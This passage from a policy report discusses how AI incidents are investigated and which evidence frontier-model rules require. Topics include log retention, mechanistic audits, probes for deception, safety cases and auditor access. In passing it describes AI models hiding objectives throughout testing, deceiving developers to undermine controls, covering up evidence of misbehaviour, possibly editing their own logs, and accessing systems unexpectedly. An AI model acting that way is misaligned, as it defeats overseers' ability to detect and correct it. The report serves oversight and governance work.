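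SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception qualifies only if the model deceives its own developer to undermine controls, does so outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, so it probably did not have to report any of them to California. If aviation's reporting rules were this narrow, investigators might not have had the Eastwind flight to help them solve the two crashes.

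Some critics think all these rules overlook motive. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* argues that existing frameworks increasingly cover reporting and causal factors, but that none explains how to investigate behaviour that looks intentional. Anthropic's July report supports this criticism. It described the inputs and the failed safeguards, as a root cause analysis under the code would, but still reached the wrong conclusion about the models.

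A first report will often be wrong about causes, so the rules need to allow for corrections. Signatories to the EU code must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Anthropic took about six weeks to replace its first explanation, which would fit within this schedule.

### Which evidence must companies keep?

Investigators can answer these questions only if someone has kept the evidence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists audit trails too poor for forensic review among the ways the governance of AI agents fails. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident reports leave out much of what investigators need, such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. Investigators need different records for each of the three kinds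 of cause the paper identifies: features of the system, such as its training data; the context, such as a malicious instruction on a web page; and the agent's own errors of understanding.

To establish what happened, investigators need the full text of the run in order, with times, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the chain of thought, and every action and its result. They also need to know which safeguards were switched on.

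For long tasks, investigators need a record of the information available to the model at each step. When a run outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The Mythos 5 run lasted more than 1,800 actions and was summarized twice. After the second summary, the share of answers acknowledging possible real-world harm rose from near zero to about 40%. An investigator who had the whole transcript but not the summaries could easily misjudge what information the model had when it acted.

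To find out why a model acted as it did, investigators must be able to run the same model again. They need the exact saved version, its settings and the software that ran it. A product name isn't enough, because a company may update the model behind it. If investigators also have the exact text, they can recompute the activations, so nobody has to store them. If a model produced a million activations for each token, at two bytes each, the activations from a run of a million tokens would fill two terabytes, while the text would take up a few megabytes.

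Investigators also benefit from a copy of the environment. The outside world changes, and Anthropic's researchers had to simulate its responses when they resampled longer stretches of the runs. A saved copy of the test machines would at least let investigators reproduce the part the developer controlled.

Investigators need the oldest evidence to judge whether an incident could recur. Anthropic could test the effect of the missing exercises only because it had kept a version of Mythos 5 from partway through training, and it could count excuses about simulations only because it had kept records of training episodes. A company that saves only the released model can still measure how often the model misbehaves, but it will struggle to discover where the behaviour came from.

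What investigators can find out also depends on how long companies keep their logs. Once the relevant rules apply, the AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company didn't identify it until August. A company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence before anyone knew about the incident. Under the EU code, signatories keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but that helps only after someone has noticed the incident.

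Keeping everything for years is risky because transcripts may contain customers' private messages, medical details or trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers and deployers keep the sensitive material and give it to investigators on request instead of publishing it. A company could also keep routine logs briefly and preserve everything connected with an incident as soon as it suspects one. Similarly, Article 73 already forbids a provider from altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A well-meaning developer could break this rule by rushing out a corrected model and deleting the old one.

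Companies should also keep the logs on a separate system that the AI can't change, because an agent with wide access to a company's computers might be able to edit its own record. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what their systems do as carefully as critical security infrastructure.

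Often no single company has all of this. Suppose a lender's AI agent sends confidential files to the wrong customer. The lender has the messages and the files, while the provider has the model and the training records. If the provider withdraws that version of the model a month later, the lender can still show what happened, but nobody can rerun it to find out why.

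## What evidence should frontier-model regulation require?

A regulator can ask for evidence before a frontier model reaches the public, whereas an incident review starts after something has gone wrong. Current rules mostly require behavioural test results and the developer's own account of the risks. None of the main rules requires mechanistic evidence, although some researchers think nobody can verify the most important safety claims without it.

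### What developers must show now

The European Union requires the most evidence. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act doesn't name the tools, so providers could have to use mechanistic methods if those methods matured.

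Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, providers that use the code to show compliance agree to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Most of the code's examples of suitable methods test the model's behaviour, such as benchmarks and experiments on how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Independent evaluators must normally run tests as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider can't find anyone qualified.

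The provider sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the release and states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Evaluators should have enough access to run their tests, which can include access to the model's internals. The AI Office can also run its own evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has much the same requirements. The version that New York's legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of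 critical harm. Under that ban, which later amendments removed, a developer would have needed evidence that could survive a dispute about whether its risks were reasonable.

The US federal government has chosen voluntary arrangements. Newsday reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. The framework was still unpublished in September, when a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the White House to release it, so outsiders could not yet tell what evidence it called for.

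Later that month several companies signed an accord with President Trump. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, it has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies design the controls themselves and then submit them to internal and outside review, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026).

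The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

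The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That covers incidents like those involving Claude Mythos 5. But an auditor would need the company's internal records to judge whether access was unexpected, because that depends on what the company expected.

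| Rule | Behavioural tests | Access to the model's internals | Mechanistic evidence | The company's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Required, normally with outside evaluators | Where an evaluation needs it | Not required | A report to the AI Office justifying the release |
| California, SB 53 | The developer chooses and summarises them | Not required | Not required | A published framework and a report on each new model |
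| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Not required | Not required | Much as in California |
| White House accord | Left to the companies and their auditors | No deadline mentions it | No deadline mentions it | Controls that each company designs, with a board review |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger legislation in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see far more than customers can, if the law gave them access to the right records. A power to block training also requires a standard of evidence that a disclosure law does not need, because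 a blocked developer will want to know what it failed to show.

### Claims that tests cannot settle

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) distinguish claims that a test can settle from claims that something is absent from the model. A test can show that a model can write malicious code, or that its error rates differ between groups by no more than a given amount. It is much worse at showing that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one throughout testing produces the same results as a model without one.

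The effect of a clean test result on the odds that a model has a hidden objective is

odds after = odds before × P(clean result | hidden objective) ÷ P(clean result | no hidden objective)

If the model always conceals its objective, the two probabilities are equal and the result changes nothing, however many tests the developer runs.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, they also compared the access to the model that the accepted evidence seemed to presume with the access outside evaluators usually get. They judged that better access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55, but that the tools verifiers would need to close it for SB 53 are not in general use.

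That comparison depends on how one reads the rules. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its assessments, which it can do truthfully without proving that its model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that complying with a law differs from verifying the claim behind it. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the primary text. They argue more persuasively that the public may mistake a disclosure for proof.

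The same company, Lexsi Labs, produced an earlier version of the argument in *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025). The paper argues that rewarding a model for good answers changes its outputs without checking the process behind them, so the model could give acceptable answers while pursuing something else. It calls for developers to build models that auditors can inspect, with permanent logs that link outputs to the circuits behind them. Insurers and large customers could then demand this evidence even where no law required it.

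Some evidence suggests that examining a model's internals helps detect misbehavior. Anthropic found misaligned actions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 only after suppressing internal representations associated with being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, such a probe would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. The probes also required the model's activations and examples known to be deceptive, and an outside auditor would often have neither.

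### What would a mechanistic audit involve?

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a mechanistic audit must meet eight requirements. First, experts in the relevant field, such as doctors, define what counts as safe. Technical auditors then find the circuits that matter and validate them. The findings must be translated into terms the experts understand, with an estimate of how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. If the developer corrects a fault, auditors must verify that the correction lasts and check what else it changed.

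*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda, shows how similar steps might work in medicine. A model advises against surgery for a 72-year-old, and the family doctor asks why. Investigators find neurons that seem to respond to the patient's age, but the same neurons might respond to any risk factor. They can test this by giving the model a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few. If the neurons respond to risk factors in general, suppressing them to remove a bias against older people will also make the model stop weighing real risks.

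A doctor using a model needs to know, for example, that it gave the patient's age more weight than strong vital signs. Telling the doctor that two neurons in layer 15 were responsible would be useless. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps doctors catch more of the model's mistakes, and would consider it a failure if it persuaded them to trust a wrong answer. Few of the explanations that researchers have tested on doctors would clearly meet that standard.

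As an example of coverage, suppose the model advises against surgery for 70% of older patients and 30% of younger patients who are otherwise identical. When auditors switch off the circuit they have found, the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10. The circuit then accounts for three-quarters of the gap in those cases, and the auditors still have to look for what causes the rest.

According to the ICML paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They can't find the relevant circuits automatically in large models, and they can't translate circuits faithfully into an expert's concepts while measuring how much the translation covers. Both failures would hamper a regulator. Without automation, a research team can spend months on one behaviour, as Google DeepMind's did when it studied Chinchilla. Without a measure of coverage, a regulator can't tell whether a clear and accurate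 explanation describes most of the mechanism or a small part.

### Objections to a mandate

A legal requirement needs a standard that two competent auditors would apply the same way. Orgad and colleagues point out that interpretability has no agreed standard of success. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on a shared benchmark, but reviewers can accept an interpretability paper for its novelty alone.

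Peer review doesn't ensure that interpretability findings can be compared. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their different methods made the results impossible to compare. If a company had submitted the first study and its auditor had carried out the second, a regulator would have had no good way to choose between them.

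A mandate could also encourage explanations that merely look good. Sengupta and colleagues warn that "explanation theater", compelling accounts that collapse under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence. Seth and Sankarapu add that a developer could train its model to have a tidy internal pattern for a probe to find, even if the computation that mattered for safety happened elsewhere in the network. A company that can't release its product without an explanation also has a strong motive to stop looking once it finds a plausible one.

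The policy writer Dean Ball has a broader objection. His essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* (Hyperdimensional, around 2024) compares neural networks to markets and biological evolution, which produce order that nobody designed. The only way to learn what some of these systems will do is to run them, because no shorter calculation gives the answer. Ball therefore expects rules demanding perfect explainability to age badly, and suspects that making a network fully understandable would require making it less capable.

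This is a good argument against requiring a complete account of a model, as is Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with the weather, but it is a weaker argument against asking about one behaviour. Forecasters can explain why a particular storm formed without predicting every gust. Ball also accepts that networks may prove interpretable enough to satisfy regulators and auditors.

### Safety cases

A regulator could require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, instead of choosing one kind of evidence. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator states a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The EU code's report to the AI Office already resembles a simple safety case.

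For a frontier model, the main claim might be that releasing it will not lead to a catastrophe. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments a developer could use, including that the model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to try. Behavioural tests suit the argument from inability. They can also support the argument from safeguards, because testers can attack the safeguards and count how often they succeed. Mechanistic evidence would be most useful for the argument from trust, which depends on how the model will act outside tests. As models become more capable, it will be harder for developers to argue that their models can't do harm.

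A safety case can combine several imperfect lines of evidence, but the benefit depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous models and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of dangerous models will get past all three. If all three fail whenever a model recognises that it is being tested, the figure stays close to 10%. A probe that is no more accurate than the behavioural tests could therefore still add a lot to a safety case if it fails on different models.

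Seth and Sankarapu accept safety cases for claims that tests can settle, but doubt that they can support a claim that a model has no hidden objective. They point out that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what these can do. Nobody can yet identify such limits for a frontier model.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe. A developer that wants to release a model starts with a similar assumption, so someone outside the company has to try to prove its safety case wrong.

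### Drafting a mandate

Suppose a regulator wrote the following rule: a developer may release a frontier model only if mechanistic evidence confirms that it reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. Seth and Sankarapu have designed a voluntary pilot around this claim, which supplies most of the details such a rule would need. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer would submit:

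- a probe that can tell from the model's activations whether a request is one it should refuse
- an experiment that identifies internal parts whose removal makes refusals fall below a set level
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the pattern or circuit appeared during that training.

An outside verifier would repeat each analysis in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the model's weights and training data confidential. The verifier would have a fixed amount of computing time, such as one day on a high-end chip, and would publish the result whether or not it matched the original.

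The pilot defines failure by setting minimum scores that the developer can't negotiate down. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples it has not seen. The AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen dangerous request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Removing the parts must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the comparison before and after training must show a positive difference.

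These thresholds would be too weak for a law. If the probe's scores for dangerous and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests will catch only about half the dangerous ones. A regulator would do better to specify the detection rate directly. The last threshold is even weaker because chance alone would produce a positive difference about half the time.

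The removal experiment could favor models whose refusals are easier for an attacker with the weights to disable. If a model has several backup mechanisms for refusing, its developer could fail the test by missing one of them. The developer would pass easily if the model's refusals depended on a single fragile circuit.

Model size is another obstacle, because the rule would be easiest to enforce on models that are probably too small to need it. Seth and Sankarapu think verifiers could run probes and smaller removal experiments in secure enclaves today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They do not expect verifiers to be able to run the full set of experiments securely in current enclaves for models above about 405 billion.

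Most importantly, the draft doesn't cover hidden objectives. The pilot accepts only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", which a verifier can check on a set of examples. "The model has no hidden objective" doesn't fit that form. A developer could meet every threshold and the regulator would still not know whether the model has a hidden objective, which is the question that prompted the demand for mechanistic evidence.

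Making release depend on the score would therefore block some safe models and let through some dangerous ones, and nobody could say how many of each. A regulator could still require the submission without setting a passing score. It would add behavioural tests if the results were bad, but would not waive any if they were good.

Seth and Sankarapu keep their proposal voluntary because the methods are immature. They would largely change their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without mechanistic evidence, or if the pilots distinguished safe models from dangerous ones no better than good behavioural tests. They suggest that if the pilots succeed, by 2028 a developer's submission under Article 55 could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit.

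### What access do outside auditors need?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) concluded that auditors can scrutinise a model far more thoroughly with access to its internals and related records than by only exchanging messages with it. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because an audit that finds no problems is weaker evidence if the auditor could only exchange messages with the model for a week than if the auditor could examine and retrain it.

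| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to prompts | Measure behaviour and try to get round safeguards |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training records and internal test results | Check the company's account and look for causes in training |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations | Use probes |
| White-box | Full use of the weights | Steer the model, remove parts or train it further |

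Access to internals is useful even to a regulator who doubts mechanistic explanations. An auditor with the weights can train a copy of the model not to refuse and then measure what it can do. This is a behavioural test, but customers usually can't run it on a frontier model. Records can matter as much as weights. In Anthropic's first auditing game, the teams that found the model's hidden objective had both the weights and the training data.

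The draft mandate would require white-box access for the removal experiment and a copy of the model from before its safety training. Companies may resist handing over that copy because competitors could learn a lot from it. Secure enclaves are meant to reduce this risk, and an auditor could also work on the company's premises without being able to copy anything.

Auditors also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train the model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests run by governments.

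Governments could also set how thorough an audit has to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is the founding framework of AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The White House accord would be easier to assess if the companies stated which level they were buying.

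AI companies will also choose and pay their own auditors. Companies do the same for financial audits, but the law regulates those auditors. An AI auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The pilot's rules would help, because the company doesn't set the minimum scores and the verifier has to publish failures. Seth and Sankarapu also warn that most organisations able to do these audits are in the United States and Britain, so other countries may have to rely on foreign auditors to enforce their own rules.

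### Who checks the interpretability claims?

A regulator that accepts mechanistic evidence also needs a way to discover errors in that evidence, perhaps years after approving the model. In June 2026 Lan and colleagues proposed continuous review to supplement peer review. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms on a shared platform, which would build up guidelines for auditors. The system would also record the assumptions and experiments behind each claim, so if an experiment failed to replicate, a regulator could see which approvals had relied on it.

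Under the guidelines, auditors would first check for common mistakes. They would ask whether the developer had tested its explanation on random examples as well as favourable ones, and whether the method also found convincing patterns in a network with random weights. If the explanation relied on a correlation, they would ask for an experiment that changed the model's internals.

Even an experiment of that kind leaves room for choice. In activation patching, researchers run the model on a harmless request x′ but copy in the activation that one part, k, had during a dangerous request x. The part's score is

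Δ(k) = F(x′ with part k copied from x) − F(x′)

where F measures how strongly the model tends to refuse. A high score suggests that the part contributes to refusals.

The ranking of a model's parts can depend on how researchers measure their effect on its behavior. Suppose the model refuses one harmless request 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. Copying in part A raises the first rate to 80%, copying in part B raises the second to 20%, and neither changes the other rate. Part A has the larger average effect on the probability of refusal (15 percentage points against 9.5), but part B has the larger average effect on the log-odds, another common measure (1.6 against 0.7). A developer could report whichever measure suited its explanation, so the rule would have to specify the measure before anyone ran the experiment.

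An open platform works best for models whose weights are public. Outsiders can't replicate an experiment on a closed frontier model unless its developer gives them access, so a regulator would have to combine continuous review with secure access and publish as much of the method as it could. Reviewers could at least try the same method on open models and report how often it failed.

Lan and colleagues warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality, and think nobody should trust an auditing system until it has been tested in practice. A regulator could test its reviewers by mixing explanations of random networks and explanations known to be wrong with genuine ones, then counting how many of the bad explanations the reviewers approve.
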